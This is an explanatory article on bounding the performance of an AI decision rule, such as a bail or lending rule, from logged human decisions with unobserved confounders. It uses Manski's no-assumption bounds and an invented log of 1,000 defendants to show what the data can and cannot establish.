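# Bounding the value of a new AI decision rule from logged human decisions with unobserved confounders

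## What logged decisions do and do not show

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made in some other way. A court considering a risk score wants such an estimate before it hands over any decisions, and so does a bank considering letting software approve loans. Both already have records of past decisions. A trial would settle how well the rule performs, but trials are slow and expensive, and few courts would release defendants at random to see who offends.

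A log of human decisions contains the outcomes of the decisions people made, but not of those they could have made instead. If the people also acted on information that nobody recorded, an analyst cannot reliably infer the missing outcomes from the recorded ones. Partial identification, an approach that the economist Charles Manski has developed since the late 1980s, deals with this by reporting the whole range of answers that the data and a stated set of assumptions allow, instead of a single number.

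### The setting and its notation

In pretrial release, for example, the log holds each past defendant's recorded covariates X (the charge, age, prior arrests), the official's decision D (1 for release, 0 for detention) and the outcome Y (1 if the defendant offended before trial, 0 if not). The log omits the unobserved confounders U, which are things the official saw that affected both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, write the existing human policy as π₀(X, U), since officials could use both, and the proposed AI policy as π(X), since it has only the recorded covariates. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) has the same structure in machine learning terms, with U as a common cause of action and reward in the old data and a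 new policy that uses only X.

Anyone can run an AI rule on old cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, contrasts this with human decisions, which take effect and so produce outcomes, but which nobody can replay. For example, we can't learn how a loan officer who had an AI adviser would have decided the same application without one. The AI rule's decisions on old cases never took effect, so they have no consequences to measure. For every case in the log, the analyst has the human's decision D and the rule's decision π(X). A case where the two differ is called a disagreement case.

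Each defendant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen after release, and Y(0), what would happen under detention. The log contains only the one that matches the decision D, so the logged outcome is Y = Y(D). This equation, which statisticians call consistency, assumes that the outcome depends on the decision alone, and not on who made it or on what happened in other people's cases. A defendant released by an algorithm must therefore behave as they would have if a judge had released them.

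The policy value of a rule is the average outcome if that rule made every decision:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Y marks an offence here, so V is an offence rate and lower is better. The officials' V is the average of Y in the log, even if their reasoning is unclear.

Detained people cannot offend, so Y(0) = 0 for everyone, and the only missing outcomes are Y(1) for the detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "selective labels" for this situation. By contrast, *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2020) studies the choice between release without payment and money bail, where the outcome is failure to appear in court. A defendant who has to pay bail may still fail to appear, so whenever the new rule disagrees with the logged decision, in either direction, the outcome under the new rule's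 decision is unseen.

### Where such logs arise

The main examples in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) are bail, consumer lending and medical testing. A loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts the terms, so D depends on both choices, and the hidden factors include whatever applicants know about their own prospects. In medical testing, D is the doctor's decision to order a test, and a heart attack is recorded only if someone looks for it. Hiring, child protection and tax audits produce similar logs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) identifies the common feature as decisions that screen people in or out, which censor the outcomes that a prediction tool is supposed to predict.

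The problem is somewhat urgent because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on cases with recorded outcomes may misrepresent a system's true performance. A developer could document such a figure in good faith and still be wrong about the people who matter most for the decision.

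The same logic applies if the AI rule is a language model. Researchers in India have already used language models to predict bail outcomes, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026). A model that reads the case file and recommends release or detention is still a function π(X), with the text of the file as X. If its answer varies from run to run, π(X) is a probability of release. Reading free text may add information to X that a spreadsheet would have left out, such as a clerk's note, and that shrinks U. But anything the official noticed and nobody wrote down remains unobserved, and a more capable model does not supply the missing outcomes. A file or training set that contains material from after the decision is a problem, because nobody could have used the resulting rule at the time.

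### A thousand defendants

The following invented log will serve throughout.

| AI rule | Officials | Defendants | Offences in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 60 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | Unseen |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 40 |
| Detain | Detain | 200 | None possible |

The officials released 700 of the 1,000 defendants, and 100 of those released offended. That is an offence rate of 10% over all defendants. The AI rule would also release 700, so any difference in offence rates could not come from detaining more people.

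To find the rule's own rate, Jung and colleagues' way of splitting the policy value is useful:

V(π) = E[Y(D) | π(X) = D] · P(π(X) = D) + E[Y(1 − D) | π(X) ≠ D] · P(π(X) ≠ D)

The first term covers the 800 cases in which the rule and the officials agree. Their outcomes are in the log and include 60 offences. The second term covers the 200 cases in which they disagree. In 100 of these, only the officials released the person. The rule would have detained these people, so their 40 offences do not count towards its offence rate. The other 100 are people whom only the rule would release. If m of them would have offended, the rule's offence rate is (60 + m) / 1,000.

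Everything now depends on m, and the log contains no direct evidence about it. As a graduate student, D'Amour encountered the same asymmetry while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Repayment records showed whether the model's caution was justified when it would have refused loans that the officers had approved, but there were no repayment records for loans the model would have made and the officers had refused.

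### Two ways of filling the gap, and what both assume

One standard remedy is to predict the missing outcomes by fitting a model of offending to the people who were released and applying it to those who were detained. Suppose X divides defendants into two groups, 700 who look low-risk and 300 who look high-risk, and the rule releases everyone in the first group and detains everyone in the second. Officials released 600 of the low-risk group, and 60 of those offended, a rate of 10%. Applying that rate to the 100 they detained gives m = 10, so the rule's offence rate is 70 in 1,000, or 7%.

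The other remedy is to reweight. Here the analyst keeps only the cases in which the officials did what the rule would have done, and counts each one more heavily the less likely the officials were to do it:

V(π) = E[ 1{D = π(X)} · Y / P(D | X) ]

The indicator 1{D = π(X)} equals one when the logged decision matches the new rule's decision and zero otherwise. Officials released six-sevenths of the low-risk group, so each released member gets a weight of 7/6, and the 60 offences become 70. The estimate is again 7%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the general form for rules that randomise, where the weight is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. Doubly robust methods combine prediction and reweighting.

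It would be a mistake to take comfort from the agreement between the two calculations. Both depend on the same assumption, which goes by the names of ignorability and no unmeasured confounding:

Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ D | X

The assumption is that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the officials' choice of whom to detain was unrelated to how those defendants would have behaved if released. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, recalls that researchers with selectively observed data almost universally assumed a version of this until the early 1970s, when economists began to question it sharply. They had good reason to, because part of an official's job is to use the hearing to judge how a defendant would behave, and detaining people based on that judgment violates the assumption.

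Both methods also need overlap, which means that officials must have released some defendants of every kind the rule would release. Without it, a prediction model has no comparable cases to learn from, and the reweighting formula divides by zero. Overlap can fail for legal reasons. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) cites New Hampshire, where a defendant under arrest for murder may be ineligible for release. An analyst can look for such failures by checking how often officials released each kind of defendant recorded in the log. Guerdan and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that both decisions have a nonzero probability given X and U together. An analyst cannot confirm this from any log, because U is unrecorded.

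### When the officials had their reasons

Now suppose the officials detained those 100 low-risk-looking people for good reasons that were not in the file. For example, one had threatened a witness in the corridor, and another had just lost the only address the court had for them. If 70 of the 100 would have offended, the rule's offence rate is 130 in 1,000, or 13%.

So the rule that seemed to beat the officials by three percentage points actually does three points worse. Both calculations are still carried out correctly and still return 7%, because the log is the same and the 600 released members of the low-risk group still offended at 10%. But those 600 are no longer representative of the 100 whom officials held back. Across the whole low-risk group, the true rate would be 130 out of 700, or nearly 19%.

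Taufiq gives the example of a drug that causes weight gain only in patients who carry a certain enzyme. Doctors who had seen the laboratory results prescribed it only to carriers, but the dataset does not include those results. Everyone in the data who took the drug gained weight, so an analyst would wrongly predict the same for the general population. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that standard estimators cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the influence of the hidden factor.

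The 7% figure could also be too high, because officials may misread people. If they detained defendants whose manner they disliked, and those defendants were safer than their records suggested, m might be 2 and the rule's offence rate 6.2%. Hidden factors are therefore a reason to distrust the 7%, but not in themselves a reason to favour the officials' decisions.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice, since the truth is missing in real data as well. Jung and colleagues examined 165,000 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office charged between 2010 and 2015. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants failed to appear. The researchers estimated the rate of failure to appear under a series of risk-threshold rules, from strict to lenient, first assuming ignorability and then using a model that allows for a hidden factor. For rules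 that would release nearly everyone, the estimate under ignorability fell below the entire range from the second model. The range was also wider for rules that differed more from the judges' decisions. Even after allowing for hidden factors, the researchers estimated that some rules would release more defendants than the judges did, with fewer missed court dates.

The direction of that gap should be read with caution because the model assumes that judges' private information was good. It requires the hidden factor to make judges more likely to set bail and defendants more likely to miss court. The widening is the more general result, and it is consistent with the invented log. The more often a rule departs from past practice, the more of its value depends on outcomes nobody saw.

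### Why a larger log does not help

A bigger dataset would not resolve this. The two possibilities, m = 10 and m = 70, produce the same log, row for row, because they differ only in people who are in detention, where their outcomes never occur. A log a thousand times larger would have 100,000 unseen cases, and the rate among them could still be either 10% or 70%.

A bigger log makes the wrong answer look more precise. With 1,000 defendants, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the 7% runs from about 5.3% to 8.7%. With a million, it runs from about 6.95% to 7.05%. If the true figure is 13%, both intervals miss it. A more flexible prediction model does not fix the problem either, because the analyst can train and test it only on people whom the officials released.

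Econometricians call this kind of obstacle an identification problem. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed imagining that we know the exact probability distribution that generates the data, as though the sample were unlimited. The uncertainty this knowledge would remove is statistical, and the rest is a problem of identification, which only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce. For example, officials could start recording their reasons, which would move some of U into X, or the analyst could use an instrument, such as the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

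The identified set for a quantity is the set of values compatible with the data distribution and the stated assumptions. The quantity is point identified if this set contains exactly one value, and partially identified if it contains more than one but excludes some possible values. Under ignorability and overlap, the identified set for the AI rule's offence rate contains only 7%. Without ignorability, it contains 7%, 13% and many other values. It still excludes some, because the 60 offences among people whom both the human decision-makers and the AI rule would release are on record, and only 100 outcomes are missing.

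## Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden factors

The AI rule's offence rate depends on 100 defendants whose outcomes are missing from the log. The rate is 60 in 1,000 if none of them would have offended and 160 in 1,000 if all of them would have. The true rate is therefore between 6% and 16%, however good or bad the officials' private information was.

Manski turned this reasoning into a general method in two papers. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, published in 1989, deals with outcomes missing from a sample, such as those of people who drop out of a survey. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989), published in 1990, deals with treatments, where the missing outcome is the one a person would have had under a different treatment. Economists call the results worst-case bounds or no-assumption bounds.

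### Filling in the unseen outcomes

Suppose every outcome lies between 0 and 1, as an offence indicator does. The policy value again splits into the agreement cases, whose outcomes are in the log, and the disagreement cases, whose outcomes under the rule are unseen:

V(π) = E[Y · 1{π(X) = D}] + E[Y(π(X)) · 1{π(X) ≠ D}]

If all the unseen outcomes are 0, the second part is zero. If they are all 1, it equals the share of disagreement cases. So:

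E[Y · 1{π(X) = D}] ≤ V(π) ≤ E[Y · 1{π(X) = D}] + P(π(X) ≠ D)

The width of this range is P(π(X) ≠ D), the share of cases in which the rule's choice differs from the logged decision, so the log lacks the outcome of the rule's choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the range for a policy that assigns everyone the same treatment. Its width is then the share of people who received a different treatment.

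In the pretrial example the range is narrower, because a detained person cannot offend. When the rule would detain someone whom the officials released, the outcome under the rule is 0, and nothing needs filling in. The only gap is the group that the rule would release and the officials detained:

P(π(X) = 1, D = 1, Y = 1) ≤ V(π) ≤ P(π(X) = 1, D = 1, Y = 1) + P(π(X) = 1, D = 0)

With the invented log, the lower bound is 0.06 and the upper bound is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The officials' own rate, taken directly from the log, is 10%, so the rule's rate minus theirs lies between −4 and +6 percentage points. Guerdan and colleagues treat their unseen terms in the same way. The officials detained some people whom the rule would release, and the share of all people who are in this group and would have offended must lie between zero and the group's total share.

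If a rule randomises, as a language model does when its answers vary, each detained defendant widens the bounds in proportion to the rule's probability of releasing that defendant.

Manski first illustrated the bound with a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and found only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the missing 42 had a home, the share who had left homelessness was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The researchers lost track of more than half of the 31 women, and the range was wider, from 10% to 65%. These samples are small, but they show that the width of the range depends only on the share of outcomes that are missing, not on what the recorded outcomes were. A court could therefore run a proposed rule on its old cases, count the people whom only the rule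 would release, and know how wide the range will be before looking at any recorded offences.

For outcomes on another scale, the width is the same share multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. The method cannot bound the average of an outcome that has no limits, such as the logarithm of a wage (Manski's example), since a few extreme values among the unseen cases could move the average by any amount. It can still bound the probability that the wage falls below a chosen figure, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

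### Why nothing narrower is possible

These bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Let m be the number of those 100 defendants who would have offended. The log is the same for every whole number m from 0 to 100, but each value gives a different offence rate for the rule, ranging from 6% to 16%. Any method that reports a narrower range from the same log must rule out some values of m by assumption.

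The 7% that came from assuming ignorability will always be inside the range, because ignorability is one way of filling in the unseen outcomes and the bounds allow every way. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, concludes from this that data of this kind cannot refute a researcher's belief that the choice of treatment was unrelated to the outcomes.

For a given rule, recording more about each defendant does not narrow the range either. An analyst can calculate separate bounds for each kind of defendant, but they average to the same 6% to 16%. The separate bounds do show that all the uncertainty is in the low-risk group of 700, where the rule's offence rate is between 8.6% and 22.9%. In the high-risk group the rate is exactly zero, because the rule detains everyone. The bounds also do not require overlap. If officials never released anyone accused of murder,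 the range for releasing such people is 0% to 100%.

"No-assumption bounds" assume nothing about the hidden factors, but they still rely on consistency. They also describe only the population in the log, and a court that adopts the rule next year may see different defendants.

### When neither outcome is known in advance

An organisation usually cares more about whether the new rule beats current practice than about the rule's value. For many decisions, no-assumption bounds can never show whether the rule is better.

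Suppose that the analyst knows neither potential outcome in advance. In the cases where the rule and the officials agree, the outcomes are identical and cancel, so the gain or loss from switching to the rule is:

V(π) − V(π₀) = E[(Y(1 − D) − Y) · 1{π(X) ≠ D}]

In each disagreement case, Y is the recorded outcome and Y(1 − D) is the unseen outcome of the opposite decision. Now imagine that the decision made no difference to any of these people, so that every unseen outcome equals the recorded one. The right-hand side is then exactly zero. Nothing in the log rules this out, because no case ever shows both outcomes. Zero is therefore always in the identified set, whatever the rule, the log or the number of cases. The full range is:

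−E[Y · 1{π(X) ≠ D}] ≤ V(π) − V(π₀) ≤ E[(1 − Y) · 1{π(X) ≠ D}]

Money bail is an example. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) treats the outcome under the rule's decision as unseen whichever way the rule and the official disagree. Suppose the stricter decision in the invented log were bail instead of detention, and that none of the 300 people who faced it missed court. The outcomes under the AI rule would then be unseen in all 200 cases where it disagrees with the officials. The rule's rate of missed court dates could be anywhere from 6% to 26%, compared with 10% for the officials, a difference of −4 to +16 percentage points.

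Real bail data give equally inconclusive ranges. In the cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analyses, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those defendants failed to appear. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of those failed to appear. From these figures, a rule that released everyone without bail would have a failure-to-appear rate between 10% and 41%, and a rule that set bail for everyone would have a rate between 3% and 72%. Both ranges include the judges' overall rate of about 13%, so either rule could do better or worse than the judges.

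Manski found the same pattern for the average effect of a treatment. Before seeing any data, we know only that the effect on a 0-to-1 outcome is between −1 and +1. The data halve the length of this range, but the narrower range always includes zero. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (Byambadalai, 2022) extends this result by showing that the worst-case range also always includes zero for the gain from switching between two rules that use only recorded information, such as two ways of deciding from years of education who gets job training.

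### When detention rules out an offence

The proof requires that we can assume every unseen outcome has the same value as the recorded one. We cannot assume this if detained people cannot offend. If the officials released someone who offended, and the rule would have detained that person, then the rule would have prevented the offence, so the two outcomes differ.

Let a be the share of all defendants whom the officials released, the rule would detain, and who offended. This is 4% in the invented log. Let q be the share whom the rule would release and the officials detained, which is 10%. Then:

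−a ≤ V(π) − V(π₀) ≤ q − a

If q is smaller than a, the whole range is below zero and the rule must have the lower offence rate. The table applies this formula to several rules that a court might try on the same 1,000 defendants.

| Rule | Newly detained | Newly released | Offence rate | Difference from officials (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone | 700 | 0 | 0% | −10 |
| Release only the 600 whom both would release | 100 | 0 | 6% | −4 |
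| Release those 600 and 30 whom officials detained | 100 | 30 | 6% to 9% | −4 to −1 |
| The AI rule | 100 | 100 | 6% to 16% | −4 to +6 |
| Release the officials' 700 and the AI rule's extra 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% to 20% | 0 to +10 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 300 | 10% to 40% | 0 to +30 |

The first two rules only detain more people, so an analyst can calculate their offence rates exactly from the log by removing the offences of people the rule would have detained and counting the rest. The last two rules only release more people, and the log doesn't show how those additional people would have behaved after release. Logged decisions are therefore much more useful for estimating how a court would fare if it became stricter than if it became more lenient.

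This is less helpful than it sounds, because detaining more people could never have raised the offence rate. The log adds the size of the reduction, which matters once detention counts as a harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes evaluations that assign a value to the decision as well as to the outcome. The second rule in the table detains 100 more people and prevents 40 offences, or one offence for every 2.5 extra detentions. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values, but the figure does not depend on any hidden factor.

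The formula also implies that no-assumption bounds can prove that a rule lowers offending only if the rule detains more people than the officials do. Such a proof requires q to be smaller than a. The rule would newly detain everyone counted in a, so a cannot exceed the share of defendants it would newly detain. For q to be smaller than a, the rule must therefore newly detain more people than it newly releases. The AI rule in the example releases exactly as many people as the officials do, so even if all 100 people it would newly detain had offended, these bounds could show at most that the rule is no worse than the officials.

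The bounds also can never prove that a rule raises offending. The known outcome of detention, no offence, is the best possible one, and it is always possible that none of the newly released people would have offended. Lending is different if the outcome is profit, because a refused loan earns nothing, which is better than a default but worse than full repayment. A rule can therefore be provably worse than the loan officers if it refuses many loans that turned out profitable and approves few new ones.

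Before using these bounds, an analyst has to check that the "known" outcome is actually known. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) studies New York bail decisions and counts both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct, with misconduct set to zero for anyone detained. That zero is true by definition for missed hearings but only an approximation for crime because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out, detention severely limits a person's ability to offend but doesn't eliminate it.

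Treating bail as detention is a more serious mistake. In the data from *Simple rules for complex decisions*, 45% of the defendants for whom judges set bail were eventually released and so could miss court. Recording everyone with bail set as unable to miss court would make the bounds look more conclusive than they are.

Medical testing data have a similar problem. Rambachan and colleagues write the recorded outcome as D × Y*, where D is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and Y* is the true condition. Every untested patient therefore has a recorded outcome of zero. That zero means only that no doctor made a diagnosis, so an analyst studying heart attacks has to treat untested patients' outcomes as missing.

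### Why start with the widest range

Manski's main argument for beginning with these bounds is what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that a conclusion becomes less credible as the analyst assumes more. Manski accepts that credibility is subjective, and the law gives no way to measure it, but it does rank methods. No-assumption bounds are the most credible and least precise. Ignorability is near the other end, because it yields a single number but few people who know how bail hearings work would believe it. Manski thinks most useful research happens between the two, and an analyst who begins with the widest range can see how much each further assumption narrows it.

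In the invented example, the AI rule's three-point advantage over the officials depends almost entirely on a guess about how many of 100 people would have offended if released. If 40 would have, the rule and the officials tie, so a court that believes the rule is better must believe the number is below 40. Among similar-looking people who were released, 10% offended. The court's belief may well be reasonable, but it is a judgment about how much the officials knew, and someone who has sat through the hearings can make it better than a statistician can.

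The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful, and it is older than Manski's work. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later played it down because the possible errors it produced were too large to be useful. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls worst-case bounds on treatment effects "often uninteresting from a practical perspective" because they so often include zero.

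This complaint is right about choosing between a new rule and current practice, and it understates the problem for decisions like money bail. For those decisions, the bounds on the difference between the two always include zero, so a court could not use them to tell which option is better.

Manski replies that the width of the range reflects the limits of the evidence. If the range is wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted. An assumption that narrows the range adds information only if it is true, and choosing one because it gives a neat answer leads to what he calls "incredible certitude". He also argues that weak assumptions give people who disagree something they can agree on. A prosecutor who trusts the officials' instincts and a defence lawyer who thinks they are prejudiced will argue about whether m is nearer to 70 or to 2, but both have to accept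 the range from 6% to 16%.

The reply is convincing about honesty, but it doesn't help the court decide. A range that includes zero still limits the harm a rule could do. Among defendants like those in the log, the AI rule cannot raise the offence rate by more than six percentage points, and a rule that newly released only 20 of the 1,000 could not raise it by more than two. That may be enough to justify a cautious trial of a small change. The limit is much less reassuring for a rule that often departs from past practice, or for a series of decisions about the same person, where the share of unseen outcomes can grow with each decision.

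## Comparing the AI rule with the people it would replace

The log records the officials' offence rate but not their accuracy. Suppose a decision counts as correct if it releases someone who would not have offended or detains someone who would have offended if released. Nobody knows whether the 300 people the officials detained would have offended if released, so the officials' accuracy is as uncertain as the AI rule's.

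Comparing only offence rates would avoid this problem, but it would favour a rule that detains everyone. Accuracy and error rates also count needless detentions as mistakes, which is a good reason to use them even though they depend on more missing information.

### Two unknown scores

As before, m is the number of would-be offenders among the 100 people whom only the AI rule would release, and it can be anything from 0 to 100. Let k be the number of would-be offenders among the 200 people whom both the rule and the officials would detain; k can be anything from 0 to 200.

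The rule is correct about 540 of the people whom both would release, 100 − m of those whom only it would release, 40 of those whom only it would detain, and k of those whom both would detain. The officials are correct about the same 540, the 60 people whom only they released and who stayed out of trouble, and m + k of the people they detained:

AI rule: 540 + (100 − m) + 40 + k = 680 − m + k

Officials: 540 + 60 + m + k = 600 + m + k

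The rule's accuracy is therefore between 58% and 88%, and the officials' is between 60% and 90%. Subtracting the officials' range from the rule's gives a difference between −32 percentage points (58% minus 90%) and +28 percentage points (88% minus 60%).

That range is valid but far too wide. To get −32, we have to set k to 0 when scoring the rule and to 200 when scoring the officials. In other words, the same 200 people would all have to be harmless and all be would-be offenders. If we take the difference before looking for its extremes, k cancels:

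(680 − m + k) − (600 + m + k) = 80 − 2m

The difference in correct decisions is between −120 and +80 per 1,000, or −12 to +8 percentage points. The 200 people whom the AI rule and the humans both detain don't affect this difference, because each of those decisions is either right for both or wrong for both.

### The general method

Guerdan and colleagues turned this cancellation into a general method. They write both scores in terms of the joint probabilities

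v_y(t, d) = P(π(X) = t, D = d, Y(1) = y)

where t is the rule's decision, d is the officials' decision, and y is 1 if the person would offend after release and 0 if not. There are eight of these probabilities. The four with d = 1 come straight from the log. The four with d = 0 are unknown, but they form two pairs, and each pair adds up to a known share of defendants. Only two numbers are therefore free, which in the invented log are m and k divided by 1,000. The analyst writes the difference between the two scores in these terms, cancels whatever appears on both sides, and finds the largest and smallest values that the rest can take.

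How much narrower the direct range is than the subtracted one depends on α, the width of the range for the share of people whom both the AI rule and the current decision-makers would detain and who would not have offended if released. Without assumptions, α equals the share whom both would detain, which is 0.20 here. For accuracy, the direct range is narrower by at least 2α, and in this example by exactly 2α, or 40 percentage points.

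For decisions with other payoffs, Guerdan and colleagues give the saving as at least 2α(u₀₀ + u₀₁), where u₀₀ is the value of detaining a harmless person and u₀₁ the value of detaining a would-be offender. This overstates the saving if both values are positive, because their formula for the separate bounds allows the whole group to be counted as harmless and also as would-be offenders. The numbers of harmless people and would-be offenders must add up to the size of the group, so the guaranteed saving is 2α|u₀₀ − u₀₁|. The two formulas agree for accuracy, where one of the values is 1 and the other is 0.

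The table applies both methods to five measures on the invented log. The last column is the minimum saving that their theorem guarantees.

| Measure | Difference from separate bounds (points) | Difference bounded directly (points) | Width saved | Guaranteed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −32 to +28 | −12 to +8 | 40 | 40 |
| Offence rate among the released | −5.7 to +8.6 | −5.7 to +8.6 | 0 | 0 |
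| Share of the detained who would have offended | −86.7 to +80 | −20 to +13.3 | 133.3 | 133.3 |
| Share of would-be offenders detained (true positive rate) | −55 to +80 | −30 to +40 | 65 | 15 |
| Share of harmless people detained (false positive rate) | −24.8 to +32.5 | −5.7 to +10 | 41.6 | 26.7 |

The method does not narrow the bounds on the difference in the offence rate among the released. Guerdan and colleagues call this rate the positive predictive value, because in their notation the "positive" decision is the one that reveals the outcome, such as release or a medical test. People whom both the AI rule and the officials would detain do not enter the rate for either side, and the officials' rate is already known, at 100 offences among 700 people, so the two rates share no unknown quantity that would cancel in the comparison.

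The reduction in uncertainty is largest for the share of the detained who would have offended, which is also a predictive value. The 200 people detained by both the rule and the officials are two-thirds of each side's total, so they account for most of the uncertainty in both scores. The uncertainty they contribute cancels completely only because each side detains 300 people. If one side detained more, the same k would-be offenders would be a smaller fraction of its total, and some of that uncertainty would remain.

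The same cancellation works with any assumption that limits how the unseen people would have behaved. Such an assumption reduces α, so cancelling is less helpful when the analyst knows more about them. It can still change a conclusion. When Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of enrolling patients in a care programme, the direct bounds excluded zero for some groups whose separate bounds did not.

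In the invented log, the direct bounds include zero on every measure. But each difference is a multiple of either 40 − m or m − 40, so the rule does better on all five measures if m is below 40 and worse on all five if m is above 40. k affects the size of some of the differences, but never their direction. A court choosing between this rule and its officials therefore doesn't have to decide which measure it prefers. This result depends on the rule and the officials releasing equal numbers of people.

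### When one mistake matters more than the other

Few courts would treat a needless detention as exactly as bad as an offence. Suppose releasing someone who offends costs 1 and detaining someone harmless costs ℓ. As before, a is the share of defendants whose offences only the rule would have prevented, and q is the share whom only the rule would release. We also need s, the share whom only the rule would detain. The people on whom both agree cancel, leaving this range for the rule's cost minus the officials':

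−a + ℓ(s − a) − ℓq ≤ difference in cost ≤ −a + ℓ(s − a) + q

The rule prevents the offences in a and needlessly detains the harmless people in s − a, and we know the size of both groups from the log. The only uncertainty is whether the people in q would offend. Releasing them lowers the loss by ℓq if all are harmless and raises it by q if all offend. If ℓ is zero, needless detention adds no loss, and the range for the change in loss is the earlier range for the offence rate, −a to q − a.

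No-assumption bounds on the offence rate alone can never show that a rule is worse than the officials. If needless detention also counts as a harm, the bounds can show this when the rule detains many people whom the officials released and who then behaved well.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, that recommends either cash bail or release without payment. In 943 cases, a judge decided without seeing the score. The score recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released without payment, and release for 89 people for whom the judge set bail. With both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the score must be less accurate than the judge if fewer than 53 of the 195 went on to offend, even if the judge was wrong about all 89 others. Only 5% of defendants in the whole trial committed a new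 violent offence. For that outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone was significantly less accurate than the judge, mainly because it would set bail for many more people who did not need it.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, for money bail, no-assumption bounds on the gain from switching rules always include zero. That result concerned how many people miss court under each rule, which depends on how defendants behave both with and without bail. Accuracy here depends only on what they would do without bail, so fewer outcomes are missing. But accuracy is a cruder measure, because it counts setting bail as correct even when someone would miss court whether or not they had to pay, in which case bail achieves nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, and that accounting for both would require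 stronger assumptions.

### Error rates and the unknown denominator

True and false positive rates are harder to bound than accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of would-be offenders who are in detention. In the invented log it is (40 + k) / (100 + m + k) for the rule and (m + k) / (100 + m + k) for the officials, so the difference is:

(40 − m) / (100 + m + k)

Here k cancels from the numerator but not from the denominator, which is the unknown number of people in the whole population who would offend if released. By contrast, the denominator for accuracy is all 1,000 defendants, and the denominator for the share of the detained who would have offended is the 300 people in detention. We can count both groups without knowing how anyone would have behaved.

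A realistic log contains many kinds of defendant, each with its own unknown offence rate among those whom officials detained. Accuracy is a linear function of these rates, so the analyst can find its highest value by setting each rate separately to whichever end of its range raises accuracy. This doesn't work for a true positive rate, because raising one kind's offence rate changes the denominator, which all the kinds share. Rambachan and colleagues show that the bounds on rates like this one are the solutions of linear-fractional programs, which maximise or minimise a ratio of two linear functions subject to linear constraints.

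A standard trick, the Charnes–Cooper transformation of 1962, turns these into ordinary linear programs. The idea is to treat one over the denominator as a new variable. For the difference above, let t = 1 / (100 + m + k), w = mt and z = kt. The problem is then to maximise

40t − w

subject to 100t + w + z = 1, 0 ≤ w ≤ 100t and 0 ≤ z ≤ 200t. Every expression is now linear. The solution is t = 0.01 with w and z both zero, which means that m and k are zero and the rule's true positive rate is 40 points higher than the officials'.

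We could have found this by trying the four combinations of extreme values for two unknowns. With 50 unknowns there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try, but linear programming software solves the transformed problem easily.

The ends of different ranges may not be possible together. The rule's true positive rate can be 40 points higher than the officials' only if none of the 200 people whom both would detain would have offended, while its false positive rate can be 5.7 points lower only if all 200 would have. The rule's best case therefore shouldn't include both figures.

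### Can a better algorithm be proved to exist?

The same care is needed when a court already uses an algorithm and someone argues that a different one would be better. In US employment law, a selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful even if it serves a genuine business need, provided that another procedure would meet the need with less discriminatory impact. Lawyers call that other procedure a less discriminatory alternative. To show that one exists, the claimant has to compare the accuracy of two algorithms, and many of the outcomes may be missing.

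Liu and colleagues study this problem for two groups of people, such as two racial groups. They describe each algorithm by its error rate in each group and the gap between the groups in how often it makes a given decision. A challenger beats the current algorithm if it is no worse on any of these three measures and better on at least one. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the results that no other algorithm beats.

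An analyst can calculate the gap in decisions exactly by running each algorithm on the log, because the gap does not depend on outcomes. Every way of filling in the missing outcomes changes the error rates of the current algorithm and all its possible challengers, which also moves the frontier.

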